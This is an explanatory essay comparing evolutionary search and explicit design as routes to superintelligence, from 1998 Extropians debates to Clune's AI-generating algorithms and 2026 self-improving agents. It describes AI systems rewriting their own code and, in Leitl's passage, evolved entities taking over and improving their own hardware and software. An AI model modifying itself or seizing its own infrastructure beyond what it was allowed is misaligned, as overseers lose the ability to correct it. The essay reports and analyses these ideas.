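# Would superintelligence be evolved or designed?

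## The question and the methods it compares

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. People who expect one to exist have argued since the late 1990s about where its software would come from. Some think the program will be too complex for any team of programmers to write, so an evolutionary algorithm, an automatic search that varies and selects candidates over many generations, will have to produce it. Others expect engineers to get there first by working out how intelligence functions and programming it directly. Still others think neither description fits how AI systems are made. All sides assume that a superintelligence is possible.

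In August 1998, a subscriber to the Extropians mailing list, an online forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, remarked that hardware was improving on schedule while software was still full of bugs. The subscriber wondered whether programs would have to generate and correct themselves by some evolutionary process. Another suggested genetic programming. Atkins (1998), in *Re: Superintelligence Software*, agreed, because he thought writing everything from scratch was beyond human ability. Two decades later, *AI-GAs*, by the computer scientist Clune (2019), described something close to a race between two paths to general AI. On one, researchers find the building blocks of intelligence and fit them together by hand; on the other, they set up an algorithm that generates general AI more or less by itself. Clune thought the second path was more likely to win, but was highly uncertain.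 In such a race, a proof that evolution could produce a superintelligence would not show that it will do so before another method does.

The word "superintelligence" does not imply either evolution or design. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and left open whether it would run on one computer, a network of them or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects, although they can do things no individual can.

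Explicit design means building a system by deciding and writing down how each part of it works. Cyc, a very large store of knowledge with software that draws inferences from it, is a nearly pure case. When Bostrom wrote, a team had been entering facts and rules of thumb into Cyc for over a decade, and he doubted that this approach would persuade a sceptic that superintelligence was in sight. An evolutionary algorithm is a search that keeps a population of candidates, varies them, scores them and lets the better ones produce the next generation. Its users need a way to recognise a good candidate but don't need to know why it is good, so the method appeals to anyone who suspects that intelligence is too complicated to understand in advance.

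### The evolutionary loop

Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, reduced the many variants of the method to a single loop. Before the loop can start, someone has to choose an encoding, which is a way of writing down a candidate so that a computer can alter it. To tune a chemical plant, for example, the computer may alter a string of 0s and 1s, which a decoding rule turns into settings for the pumps, heaters and coolers. The choice matters because a poor encoding can add false peaks that did not exist in the original problem, and the search can get stuck on them.

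The computer then creates a first population, often at random, and scores each member with the fitness function, the rule that determines what selection favours. Each generation then repeats the same steps, starting with variation. Mutation makes a small random change to a copy of one parent, such as flipping a bit. Crossover combines two parents. For example, cutting 11110000 and 00001111 in the middle and swapping their second halves produces 11111111 and 00000000. The fitness function scores the new candidates, and selection picks the parents of the next generation, either from the offspring alone or from offspring and parents together. As in nature, there are usually more offspring than places. The survivors pass on their encoding with its accumulated changes, and this inheritance allows small gains to add up. The loop stops when a candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs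 out.

How much crossover helps depends on the problem. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) cites one case in which mutation and crossover together take a polynomial number of steps, while a simple mutation-only algorithm takes an exponential number. Crossover helps much less on a more natural problem, finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, where it reduces the number of steps from on the order of $n^4$ to on the order of $n^3 \log n$.

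### Four methods with similar names

Several groups developed this loop independently, and their different names for it have caused confusion ever since. John Holland's genetic algorithms classically work on fixed-length strings of 0s and 1s and rely mainly on crossover, with mutation playing a minor role.

Genetic programming is an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are computer programs. John Koza founded a school that evolved tree-structured code in a subset of Lisp. Leitl (1998), in *Re: Semi-Automated Programming*, saw no real difference between genetic programming and genetic algorithms, since code is just data that something interprets. This is fair as a point about definitions, but programs tolerate random changes much less well than most bit strings do.

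Evolution strategies work on lists of real numbers. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed them for engineering problems at the Technical University of Berlin in the 1960s. Their first version kept a single list, added normally distributed noise to every number in it, and retained the new list if it was no worse than the old one. The size of the noise matters a great deal, and later versions adjust it during the search. In *Evolutionary Algorithms for Parameter Optimization*, Bäck, Kononova and colleagues (2023) still consider a 1996 descendant, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, the state of the art in this family. It uses recent successful steps to estimate which directions are worth trying next. The weights of a neural network are also a long list of real numbers, so this branch of evolutionary computation competes most directly with ordinary network training.

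Evolutionary programming, in the strict sense that Altenberg (2016) records in *Evolutionary Computation*, is Lawrence Fogel's method from the 1960s for evolving finite-state machines, very simple automata described below. Participants in the debate about superintelligence usually use the phrase more loosely, to mean any evolution of programs. For example, when Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, announced an addition to his plan for a self-improving AI, the heading paired "neural networks and evolutionary programming". The text beneath it described small evolving processes inside a larger designed system, and none of it depended on finite-state machines. Specialists had blurred the terms too. The separate branches united under the name evolutionary computation in the early 1990s, and by 1997 Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel were warning that the old labels could mislead.

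### A worked example: twenty bits

One simple task is to find the string of twenty 1s among all 20-bit strings, with the number of 1s as the score. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, such strings, so blind guessing without repeats takes about 524,000 tries on average and, at worst, has to try every string.

The simplest evolutionary algorithm for the job has a population of one and no crossover. It starts from a random string, which will contain about ten 1s. It copies the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/20, so one bit changes on average. If the copy has at least as many 1s as the original, it replaces the original. The algorithm then repeats the copying and comparison with the string it kept.

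Hwang and Witt (2019), in *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis*, give a very exact formula for the expected number of rounds on a string of $n$ bits:

$$e\,n \ln n - 1.8925\,n + \tfrac{e}{2}\ln n + 0.598$$

For twenty bits this comes to about 130. A cruder upper limit, $e\,n\,(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n)$, gives 196. A variant that flips exactly one randomly chosen bit each time needs about 58.

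When $k$ zeros remain, the chance that a copy corrects exactly one of them and disturbs nothing else is $(k/20)(19/20)^{19}$, or roughly 0.019 times $k$. With ten zeros left that is 19%, so an improvement takes about five copies on average. With one zero left it is below 2%, and the average wait is 53 copies, so the last bit alone accounts for a large part of the total rounds. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) uses the fact that progress slows in proportion to the number of zeros left to prove in a few lines that the total grows no faster than $n \log n$, where $n$ is the string's length. The number of strings a blind search must try grows much faster. With forty bits, the guesser would need 1.1 trillion strings and the evolutionary algorithm about 330 rounds.

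The algorithm needs far fewer evaluations than guessing because the score gives partial credit. A string with thirteen 1s scores higher than one with twelve, so the algorithm can keep each correct bit and work on the rest, while the guesser has to get all twenty right at once. If the score were 1 for the perfect string and 0 for everything else, every imperfect copy would tie with its parent, the algorithm would wander at random, and the expected number of evaluations would return to the order of a million. A misleading score is even worse. Hwang and colleagues mention specially constructed functions on which this algorithm needs on the order of $n^n$ steps. For twenty bits that is a 27-digit number, and trying every string would be far quicker.

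Whoever wrote "count the 1s" already knew the answer, so the example is partly rigged. But as Hwang and Witt point out, the same analysis covers any hidden target string if the score is the number of matching positions, and the algorithm never has to see the target. Something must still supply a score that rises steadily as candidates get closer, and whether anyone could write such a score for intelligence is a much harder question than the arithmetic.

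### Turing's child machine and Fogel's predictors

The comparison between building a mind and evolving one goes back to the first years of computing. In 1950 Alan Turing considered what it would take to program a machine that could pass for a human in typed conversation. He doubted that it would need more than a billion binary digits of storage, and he estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be thrown away, but he wanted a faster method.

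Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He didn't expect anyone to find a good "child machine" at the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, partly because survival of the fittest is a slow way of measuring advantages. The experimenter also doesn't have to rely on random mutations, since someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would help. The method is therefore a form of evolution in which a designer chooses many of the mutations.

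Turing observed that when a pupil is taught only by rewards and punishments, the amount of information it receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. The same limit applies to fitness functions. An evolutionary algorithm often gets little more than a single score for each candidate, however many parts the candidate has.

Fogel went further and left the changes to chance. Fogel, Angeline and Fogel recall in *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines* that evolutionary programming began as an alternative way of generating artificial intelligence. Fogel, Owens and Walsh presented the approach at book length in *Artificial intelligence through simulated evolution* (1966). They held that intelligent behaviour combines the ability to predict one's environment with the ability to turn each prediction into a suitable response, given some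 objective, so they set out to evolve predictors.

The environment was a string of symbols. Each candidate was a finite-state machine, which has a small number of internal states and reads one symbol at a time. The current state and the incoming symbol determine the machine's output symbol and its next state. Fogel's group treated each output as a prediction of the next symbol in the string and scored the machine on its predictions. In the original experiments, three machines produced three mutated offspring, and the group gave all six the same test and kept the best three. After every five rounds, the best machine predicted a new symbol and the string grew by one. A mutation could add a state, delete a state, change the starting state, change an output symbol, or redirect a transition between states.

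Later work gives an idea of how much computation the method needs. Fogel and Fogel (1986), in *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming*, ran it on a repeating pattern of twelve binary symbols. In one run, a perfect predictor with eight states appeared by the 63rd prediction. The full run of 196 predictions scored 12,603 offspring machines, a large number for a pattern that a person could memorise in a minute. Results also depended on settings that the experimenters chose. Thirty earlier runs had produced no perfect predictor, but when the Fogels set the chance of adding a state at 30% and of deleting one at 10%, five out of ten runs succeeded.

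### Written, evolved and trained parts

Even this small system had parts with different origins. The Fogels wrote the scoring rule and the mutation odds, and selection produced the machines. Most later systems are mixed in the same way. Gradient descent is another method, which computes how a model's error depends on each adjustable number in it and shifts them all to reduce the error. Nobody sets the resulting numbers by hand, and the method doesn't require a population of candidates or random variation. People often call such systems "designed" because engineers built them, or "evolved" because nobody understands them in detail, but both labels obscure where the working parts came from.

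Computer vision went through several of the possible combinations. According to Clune, researchers first tried to program vision directly, which worked poorly. They then designed detectors for edges and textures by hand and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. From about 2012 they trained whole networks on data, though people still chose the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) until automated searches began to find better ones than people did. An image classifier can therefore have a training procedure that people wrote, an architecture that a search found and weights that gradient descent produced. Clune's "manual" path is also mixed, and much broader than explicit design, because many of its building blocks are components of trained networks.

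When evolution and human designers both contribute to a system, it matters which did the inventing. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, distinguishes an outer search that does the bulk of the "real design work" from one that only adjusts a handful of readable settings in code that humans wrote. An evolutionary algorithm that picks the number of layers in a network is the second kind, and humans have done most of the design work. If the algorithm had to discover how the system learns and reasons, starting from little more than a fitness function, evolution would have done most of it. People who predict an evolved superintelligence are making this second, much stronger claim.

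## The case for evolving a superintelligence

The August 1998 exchange on the Extropians list began with *Superintelligence Software* (boogie woogie, 1998). The poster had read a good deal about computers overtaking the brain but almost nothing about the software they would run. In the poster's summary, computing power reaches the level of the brain, nanotechnology matures, "AND THEN A MIRACLE OCCURS", and the software exists. Nobody had a firm idea of how the mind works, so the poster asked whether anyone could explain how the software would come about.

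Some of the replies proposed evolution, on very different scales. In *Software quality & progress*, Ust (1998) suggested genetic programming and also told developers to start using the testing methods they already had. That summer, U.S. News reported that more than 400 genetic programming specialists were due at a conference in Madison, Wisconsin, to discuss the field's growing success in industry. Atkins thought the only path to human-level AI was to evolve it inside a completely realistic virtual world, which would replay how humans came to be, hopefully much faster. He cited Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* as a demonstration.

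Genetic programming needs somebody to write a fitness function. In Atkins's world, survival could serve as the score, but a computer would have to simulate that world. Bostrom had run into the fitness function problem the previous October. He thought it plausible that a genetic algorithm or learning rule short enough to fit on the back of an envelope could reach superintelligence, given enough hardware and unlimited interaction with the outside world. But someone would have to turn "intelligent" into a test that a computer could apply, because grading every candidate by hand would take too long. A fixed IQ test wouldn't work, since it would produce networks that could answer only those questions.

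### Leitl's argument

Eugene Leitl, a regular on the list who wrote from a Munich university address, made the fullest case for evolution in scattered posts between 1998 and 2001. His main argument was that evolution had already produced human intelligence, which proved the method could work. In May 2000, in a discussion of Yudkowsky's plan for a self-improving AI (which he admitted he hadn't read yet), Leitl asked what general method anyone has for producing intelligent systems. He answered that evolutionary algorithms, applied to the descriptions of algorithms, are the only one "we certifiedly know works".

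The existence proof also shows that a process can produce something more complex than itself, so a mind smarter than ours wouldn't necessarily need a designer smarter than us. Hal Finney, another member of the list, had argued that people of ordinary intelligence evidently can't work out how to build AI, or they would have done it years ago. Leitl replied that "co-evolution is dirt stupid, yet it came up with us" (coevolution is the evolution of populations in response to one another).

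Engineers might try to copy the brain instead. Leitl thought this would be hard because humans "don't come with a manual" and our evolution did not favour brains that are easy for their owners to understand. He also suspected, though he said it was a guess, that anyone who did fully understand the brain would find an evolutionary algorithm running close to the hardware.

Leitl also argued from the limits of ordinary software. In October 2000 he wrote that validated methods exist for writing programs with few defects, but that only a tiny fraction of the industry uses them and they don't scale to high complexity. He could see nothing except evolutionary algorithms that would deliver "adaptive, robust, complex systems", where robust meant getting gradually worse under strain instead of failing all at once. He compared conventional programs to a dog that runs well until it crosses a certain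 pattern of tiles with the sun at a certain angle, and then crashes. In 1999 he had written that "human-coded AI will never become relevant". He thought people could set up the conditions from which intelligence would emerge, but couldn't code it all by hand.

Large programs are hard to write without defects, but it doesn't follow that people would have to write a large program to build a superintelligence. If Bostrom's back-of-the-envelope learning rule exists, a person could write it in an afternoon, and the system's complexity would come from what it learned.

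Leitl also thought that human designers were too expensive and took too long to produce, since each one takes decades, so he wanted to need as few experts as possible. When he listed the advantages of evolving hardware in July 1998, he put removing the "human programmer bottleneck" first. The user would only have to define fitness, which could be as informal as saying "I want a filet mignon". Leitl didn't try to establish whether skilled people really are the bottleneck. His example is also an easy case, because anyone can tell a good steak from a bad one, whereas nobody in 1998 knew how to tell whether one feeble program was slightly closer to general intelligence than another.

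His experimental evidence came from field-programmable gate arrays, or FPGAs, chips whose internal connections can be reset by software. Selection had produced circuits for small tasks that were much more compact than a human designer's, with tangled feedback loops that reminded Leitl of the brain. He conceded that "so far this doesn't scale to high-complexity tasks".

### Evolving the mutations first

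Leitl blamed this failure on the experiments. Anders Sandberg, who had tried evolving neural networks and their learning rules, told him in 2001 that evolutionary algorithms were great for specialised modules and lousy at less well-defined problems. Leitl answered that nobody had a real evolutionary algorithm yet. He said populations were tiny and runs were short because scoring each candidate took so long. Experimenters would pick an encoding they liked, fix the mutation function (the rule that turns a parent into an altered copy), run a few rounds, and complain that the approach didn't scale.

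Leitl argued that in living things, the mutation function and the material it works on have adapted to each other over a very long time. A genetic change can move a limb to another part of the body without turning it into a random lump of tissue. He wanted an evolvable system to have two properties. It should contain long chains of equally fit variants, so that a population can drift far without losing fitness. It should also have variants that behave very differently within a few steps of any point on such a chain. Ordinary machine code has neither property, because changing a single bit usually breaks the program. For this reason, in a passage that Samantha Atkins quoted in October 2000, he spoke of growing "a solution" rather than "a program".

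So Leitl proposed to evolve the mutation function first. The computer would hold a population of small machine-code programs that alter other programs. They would run inside a simulated PC, where a crash does no harm. The system would discard any that accessed forbidden memory or ran out of time, and the survivors would alter other members of the population. Leitl said hardly anyone had the knowledge to write such a program by hand, so the computer should find it from scratch. Once it found a good mutation function, the fitness landscape would become much smoother and evolution proper could begin. The procedure would have to be repeated for each new kind of hardware or code.

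Matt Gingell explained the same day why this could help, using an example from Richard Dawkins. If separate genes control the lengths of an animal's two legs, a mutation in one of them leaves it walking in circles. If one gene controls both, a mutation produces a taller or shorter animal that can still walk. Similarly, in a program, replacing a call to Build_Nest with a call to Dig_Hole is more likely to do something sensible than changing the memory address in a jump instruction. A good mutation function is in effect a rule of thumb about which changes are worth trying, and Gingell thought one could also evolve rules of thumb for finding such rules. Samantha Atkins preferred to have the computer recombine instructions, functions and whole components, with some description of what each piece means. She would flip bits only in very small algorithms, if at all.

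In October 2000 Leitl described evolving a creature with one set of inputs for its senses, one set of outputs for its movements, and a large network of simple automata between them, each able to affect others it was connected to. Animals are born "anything but randomly wired", so the genome would encode the machinery that lays down the first connections and the rules by which experience adds and removes them. It would also include the mutation function. For hardware he suggested about a thousand cheap signal-processing chips in a cubic lattice, which could update a billion one-byte cells roughly a hundred times a second. Molecular circuits would come later. If this search found a general way of making digital systems act intelligently, the resulting entities could take over and improve their own hardware and software together. Leitl thought that step potentially so dangerous that people should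 approach it "very, very carefully".

Sandberg's main objection was the amount of computation required. The only way to score a mutation function is to see how well evolution goes with it, and luck affects the result, so each trial needs repeating. With $N$ mutation functions, $M$ candidates evolving under each and $k$ repeats, he counted $kNM$ evaluations for every generation of the mutation functions. Even fairly small numbers, such as $N = 50$, $M = 100$ and $k = 10$, give 50,000 evaluations, and adding another level of evolution would require more. Leitl answered that evolvable hardware and clusters of computers would help, and that an algorithm whose mutation rule never changes is sure to stay suboptimal.

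More hardware doesn't answer the objection Sandberg made the following year. He said that a good mutation function depends on the problem, and that arbitrary, ill-defined and complex problems have no good ones. Life only had to solve the problem of staying alive. Leitl agreed that the function depends on the problem. He called his own account of how biology had found a good one "pure speculation" and thought that getting started might take several decades of hard work. His position had changed since 1999, when he said that once a good evolvable nucleus was running, the initial conditions wouldn't affect the final result. By 2001 he was saying that even computers filling the space around a star would produce nothing if the starting parameters were wrong. Somebody, or some earlier search, has to find those parameters, which leaves more work for a designer than his slogans suggest.

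Hugo de Garis, who led a brain-building group in Kyoto, was trying something close to this. In Times Higher Education's *Cutting edge* (1999), he described a machine that could evolve a circuit module of more than 1,000 artificial neurons in about a second. He planned to join 64,000 modules into an artificial brain for a robot kitten. Evolving them all would take about 18 hours at that rate. He expected later technology to yield "godlike brains", with vastly more capacity than ours. But in his scheme a human engineer specified the function of every module and a human "brain architect" decided how to connect them. Evolution produced only the circuits within the modules, so people still had to design the brain as a whole, which Leitl thought they couldn't do. Leitl considered de Garis smart but short of hardware, and far from guaranteed to succeed.

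### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune reached a similar position in 2019 from within mainstream machine learning. He favoured learning as much as possible automatically, using what he called an AI-generating algorithm. In nearly the same terms as Leitl, he used the existence proof to argue that this is "the only approach that we are certain can work", because it has already worked on Earth. He acknowledged that natural evolution took unfathomable amounts of computation, but hoped researchers could identify what made it work and reproduce that without "a planet-sized computer".

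Clune's objection to human design is the number of parts, whereas Leitl's was defective code. Clune observed that most researchers publish one building block of intelligence at a time, such as a kind of memory or a better way of exploring, on the unspoken assumption that somebody will eventually put them all together. He listed dozens of blocks and didn't know how many more are missing. A version of one block that works well with some others may work badly with the rest, and each block may be an opaque trained network, so debugging the whole would be miserable. The largest combinations he knew of had between about six and thirteen blocks. Combining all of them might need something like the Apollo programme, but scientists advance their careers by working in small teams that publish a few papers a year.

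Clune's other main premise is that learned parts have historically replaced hand-written ones, first in computer vision and then in speech recognition and translation. By 2019, automated searches had produced record-setting network architectures on CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard image-recognition tests that human experts had worked on for years. Clune expected the same shift in how machine learning systems themselves are designed.

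The history supports automation, but it gives much less support to evolution in particular, because gradient descent replaced hand-made features in vision. Clune himself wrote that the outer process that produces good learners could use many algorithms, and that "evolution is not required". His case is therefore broader than Leitl's and easier to defend, but he could turn out to be right with hardly any evolution involved.

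Clune divided the work into three "pillars". One is to learn the architecture, using a search that proposes network layouts, trains each one and favours those that learn best. The human brain has many different modules wired together in a particular way, and he found the idea of designing anything like it by hand daunting.

Another pillar is to learn the learning algorithm. One method keeps ordinary gradient descent and looks for starting weights from which a network can learn any task in a family in a few steps. Another trains a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself and so serves as memory, on many tasks that require learning. Eventually the network can learn new tasks through its activity alone, without changing its weights. This appealed to Clune because it resembles evolution on Earth, a slow process that produced brains that learn quickly. His group had trained networks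 to learn 600 tasks in sequence while largely avoiding a common fault, in which learning a new task overwrites what the network learned before.

Clune considered the remaining pillar, generating the environments in which the learning takes place, the hardest. It raises Bostrom's question about the fitness function again. Clune doubted that anyone could define general intelligence well enough to score it, and thought a score would be of little use anyway. He borrowed an example from the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman: if you start with bacteria and select for performance on IQ tests, every candidate scores zero, so selection can't favor any of them. Selecting for a score can also rule out the steps that lead to the goal. The microwave oven came out of radar research, but a sponsor who only rewarded devices for heating food faster would never have funded radar.

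Stanley and Lehman showed that an algorithm that rewards only new behaviour, and ignores the goal, can solve some problems on which goal-directed search gets stuck. The networks it produced also showed more varied behaviour when perturbed, which is one measure of evolvability. But Clune's group found that these networks were no faster at adapting to new tasks.

His preferred answer was open-ended search, which keeps producing new challenges and solutions to them, in the hope that one of the solutions will eventually be general AI. Nobody has to define intelligence beforehand, because "we will know it when we see it". An early attempt, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer or POET, trained simulated robots on obstacle courses. When a robot could handle its course well enough, POET copied the course with a small change. It kept the new course only if at least one robot in the population didn't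 find it too hard and none found it too easy. A copy of the robot that did best on the new course then began training there, while the existing robots kept training on their own courses. Robots could also switch courses later, and in many cases one trained elsewhere did much better on a course where the current robot was stuck.

POET could only vary the hills, gaps and tree trunks, so it would never have produced a robot that plays chess. Clune wanted an encoding that could express any possible learning environment, which he called "Darwin Complete", and suggested using neural networks to generate the environments. The generator would need a reward function to select which of the endless possible environments are worth generating, and on what that function should be, Clune wrote, "I do not have an answer". His approach replaces the problem of testing for intelligence with the problem of choosing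 environments, which is still unsolved.

### Open-endedness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers in open-endedness, the study of systems that keep inventing without a fixed goal, have since found a shortcut that Leitl didn't foresee. Foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, include today's language models and are very good at producing variations on an existing example. This lets them serve as general mutation operators, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). Leitl wanted a machine to discover from nothing how to change a program without wrecking it, and Samantha Atkins wanted the changes to respect what each piece of code means. A language model does a good deal of both. But it learned how from an enormous amount of human writing, which natural evolution didn't have, so success by this route would be weak evidence of what blind variation can do.

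*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which Clune co-wrote, comes close to Leitl's idea of letting the mutation function itself evolve. Zhang and colleagues started from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent repeatedly modifies its own code and successful versions go into an archive from which later ones branch. In that system, a fixed, handwritten procedure decides what the agent should try to improve. Zhang and colleagues made that procedure editable too. Their system roughly matched the original's gains in coding and clearly beat it at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. They then moved evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all the benefit came from the part that modifies agents rather than the part that performs tasks, so the system had learned something general about how to improve.

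The underlying language model never changed during these experiments. People set the tests and, in the main runs, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say the results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

Generated environments have also become more practical. *SIMA 2* (2025) takes up Clune's idea of a Darwin-complete environment and describes a Google DeepMind agent that acts in virtual worlds. The agent practised in worlds created by Genie 3, a neural network that generates interactive scenes. A model based on Google's Gemini scored its attempts, and the agent then trained on its own experience. This follows Clune's programme, with training in place of natural selection. The agent improved on nearly all the training tasks, and on most tasks in natural-looking worlds it hadn't practised in.

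*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes generating new tasks in a way that leads to continued progress as an open problem. Many earlier measures of how interesting a task is can only explain afterwards what a system learned from it, but a self-improving system needs to predict this before it uses computation on the task.

Investors haven't waited for a solution. Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which came out of secrecy in May 2026 with $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. On its home page, Recursive gives a short version of the 2019 argument: evolution produced human intelligence and hand-designed methods keep being replaced, so the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. This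 version adds cultural evolution to the Darwinian kind, and "AI-driven processes" now replace the hand-designed methods. Clune linked the company directly to his 2019 paper when he announced it. In his essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he uses "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" interchangeably. In 2000, self-improving AI was Yudkowsky's project, which Leitl was arguing against, so the two camps are now much closer.

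Clune told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, that the chance of a self-improving AI was about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Zitong Yang, who had just finished a doctorate on the subject, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI isn't good enough at judging its own results. Yang called verification the real gap; Bostrom raised a version of this difficulty in 1997. The Decoder noted that Recursive had published no concrete technical results at its launch. By July its chief executive, Richard Socher, was saying that its automated research system "can outperform years of human optimization", quoted in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*.

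### What has to be true

The existence proof shows only that evolution can produce human-level intelligence. Further assumptions must hold for evolution to produce a superintelligence before any other method does, and any of them could be false.

1. Evolution's success on Earth has to mean that a repeat is reasonably likely. One success doesn't establish that, particularly as any species able to ask the question will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet.
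2. A computer has to be able to reach the same result with a tiny fraction of nature's trials, since nobody can afford the original number.
3. Programs, or whatever else evolves, have to be improvable by small changes. If that takes a special encoding or mutation function, finding it has to be easier than designing a mind.
4. Methods that work on small circuits and obstacle courses have to keep working on very large systems.
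5. Selection needs a usable signal. Either someone can score partial progress towards general intelligence, or open-ended search has to get there without such a score, instead of producing endless novelties of some other kind.
6. Human design has to be too slow. Intelligence would have to need more complexity than teams can manage, or capable designers would have to be so scarce that automatic search overtakes them.
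7. Evolution has to do most of the inventing. If gradient descent does it, or a language model that learned from human work, then Leitl was right that people wouldn't code the thing by hand and wrong about what would replace them.

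## The case for designing it by hand

Like Leitl's argument for evolving a superintelligence, the argument for designing one starts from the fact that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it. An engineer who understands what the parts are for should therefore need far fewer attempts. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this on the Extropians list from 1998, and later as a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that hoped to build such a system.

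In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky described evolution as the extreme case of design-and-test, in which the designer's intelligence is zero. Mutations are random, and nothing in the process looks ahead. The tests are crude because natural selection can only compare whole organisms. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) that evolution can't try ten livers in one body and keep the best, whereas an engineer can test a single part on its own.

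He thought designers had the greatest advantage in making changes that are useful only in combination. Suppose an eye needs separate genes for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and 20% of a population carries each gene independently. Only one individual in 3,125 has all five, so selection can rarely favour a complete eye. A designer can plan all five and install them at once, while evolution has to spread them one after another, and each has to be useful when it appears.

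Yudkowsky's other example was the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter "words" of DNA specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Several words are redundant, and reassigning one to a new amino acid would allow new kinds of protein. But it would also corrupt every existing gene that uses that word, unless millions of other changes happened at once. Programmers coordinate changes like this all the time, though on a smaller scale.

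He thought designing a mind would be hard. He blamed the past failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that all of intelligence would follow from one simple principle, and he expected a working mind to need many specialised parts that depend on one another. This is a problem for the design position, because the more parts a mind needs, the less likely a team is to be able to write them all. He answered that the team would only have to write crude versions of the parts that worked together as a complete but very stupid mind, which would then help with the rest.

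### Seed AI

Yudkowsky called this a seed AI, a designed program meant to understand and improve its own design. He thought self-improvement would only begin to help once the program had some general intelligence, so a trivial program couldn't pull itself up from nothing. He called getting to that level "a heroic feat in itself".

Yudkowsky expected the early stages to be undramatic. At first the program could only make code run faster without changing what the code does. Later it could identify what a piece of code is for, and so recognise that two ways of storing a list do the same job. After that it could invent new algorithms and check whether they made its thinking more useful, and eventually it could work out how a new process would contribute to its overall intelligence. Human programmers would do most of the inventing for much of this time, but Yudkowsky thought a program might overtake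 people at programming before it matched them at other things. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who draws one pixel at a time, and suggested giving the AI a built-in sense for code, much as people have one for shapes.

Yudkowsky thought this process would differ from anything in nature because the thing doing the improving would itself improve. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson pressed him on why growth in intelligence should suddenly speed up so much. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution is a case of "A" being optimized by "B", because natural selection improves people but people don't improve natural selection. A seed AI would be "C" being optimized by "C". His later essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about culture. Science builds on earlier science, but the brains that do the work have stayed much the same, and whoever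 discovered Bayes's theorem couldn't rewrite their own brain to reason by it. The essay mentions a few cases in which evolution changed how evolution works, such as the invention of sex, but treats them as rare enough to mark epochs in the history of life.

In another message that week, Yudkowsky put the distinction into an equation:

$$y' = P(y)$$

Here $y$ is the system's intelligence and $y'$ is the rate at which it grows, which depends on $y$ itself. In human history, the rate depended on something outside the system, such as evolution. He offered the equation only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies, and said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it.

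The equation also leaves open whether progress speeds up, because that depends on the shape of $P$. Growth accelerates if a smarter system finds improvements faster, but slows if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find. Hanson thought the slower case fit experience better, since people take the big, easy gains first and most progress then comes from many small improvements. Hal Finney raised a related objection in October 2000, arguing that more intelligent brains will be more complex and that their complexity could grow faster than their ability to understand it, in which case self-improvement would "fizzle out". Yudkowsky expected long stalls interrupted by sudden jumps. He had no system to measure, so he relied mostly on his own model of how the design would behave in expecting the jumps to outweigh the stalls.

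### The argument from population size

Yudkowsky's most specific argument against evolving a seed AI was about hardware. If every candidate is a complete seed AI, breeding them takes enough computing power to run perhaps a thousand, while a design project only has to run one. Yudkowsky did not find it plausible that people could run a thousand evolving seed AIs before they could build one that enhanced itself. In 2002 he assumed computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months. At that rate a thousandfold increase takes about fifteen years, and the breeders would still have to wait for many generations after that.

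This is a good argument against breeding minds that somebody already knows how to write, but a weaker one against using evolution to find out what to write. A team with enough hardware for one seed AI gains nothing from that hardware until it has the program, and if working out the program takes more than fifteen years, the head start is gone. Breeders can also start with small candidates, as nature did, and run them in turn, instead of beginning with a thousand complete minds. Yudkowsky compares one design that works with a thousand candidates that might, which assumes that the designers have already solved the hard part.

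In 2001 Yudkowsky gave another version of the argument that did not depend on how many complete minds a computer can hold. Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of computation for improving a piece of itself, and each test of a change uses 10. It could use 990 units to think of one very good change and then test it. It could also make ten attempts with 90 units of thought each, fifty with 10 units each, or a hundred with no thought at all. He expected thinking to be the better use of computation except when the piece was very small.

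He gave no probabilities, and the answer depends on them. If a change backed by 90 units of thought has a 10% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, then ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. The single idea that takes more thought has to do better than that to be worth the effort. It may well do so for a component the AI understands, but if nobody understands the component, extra thought may add little, and tests that need less thought could work better. Leitl thought everyone was in roughly this second situation.

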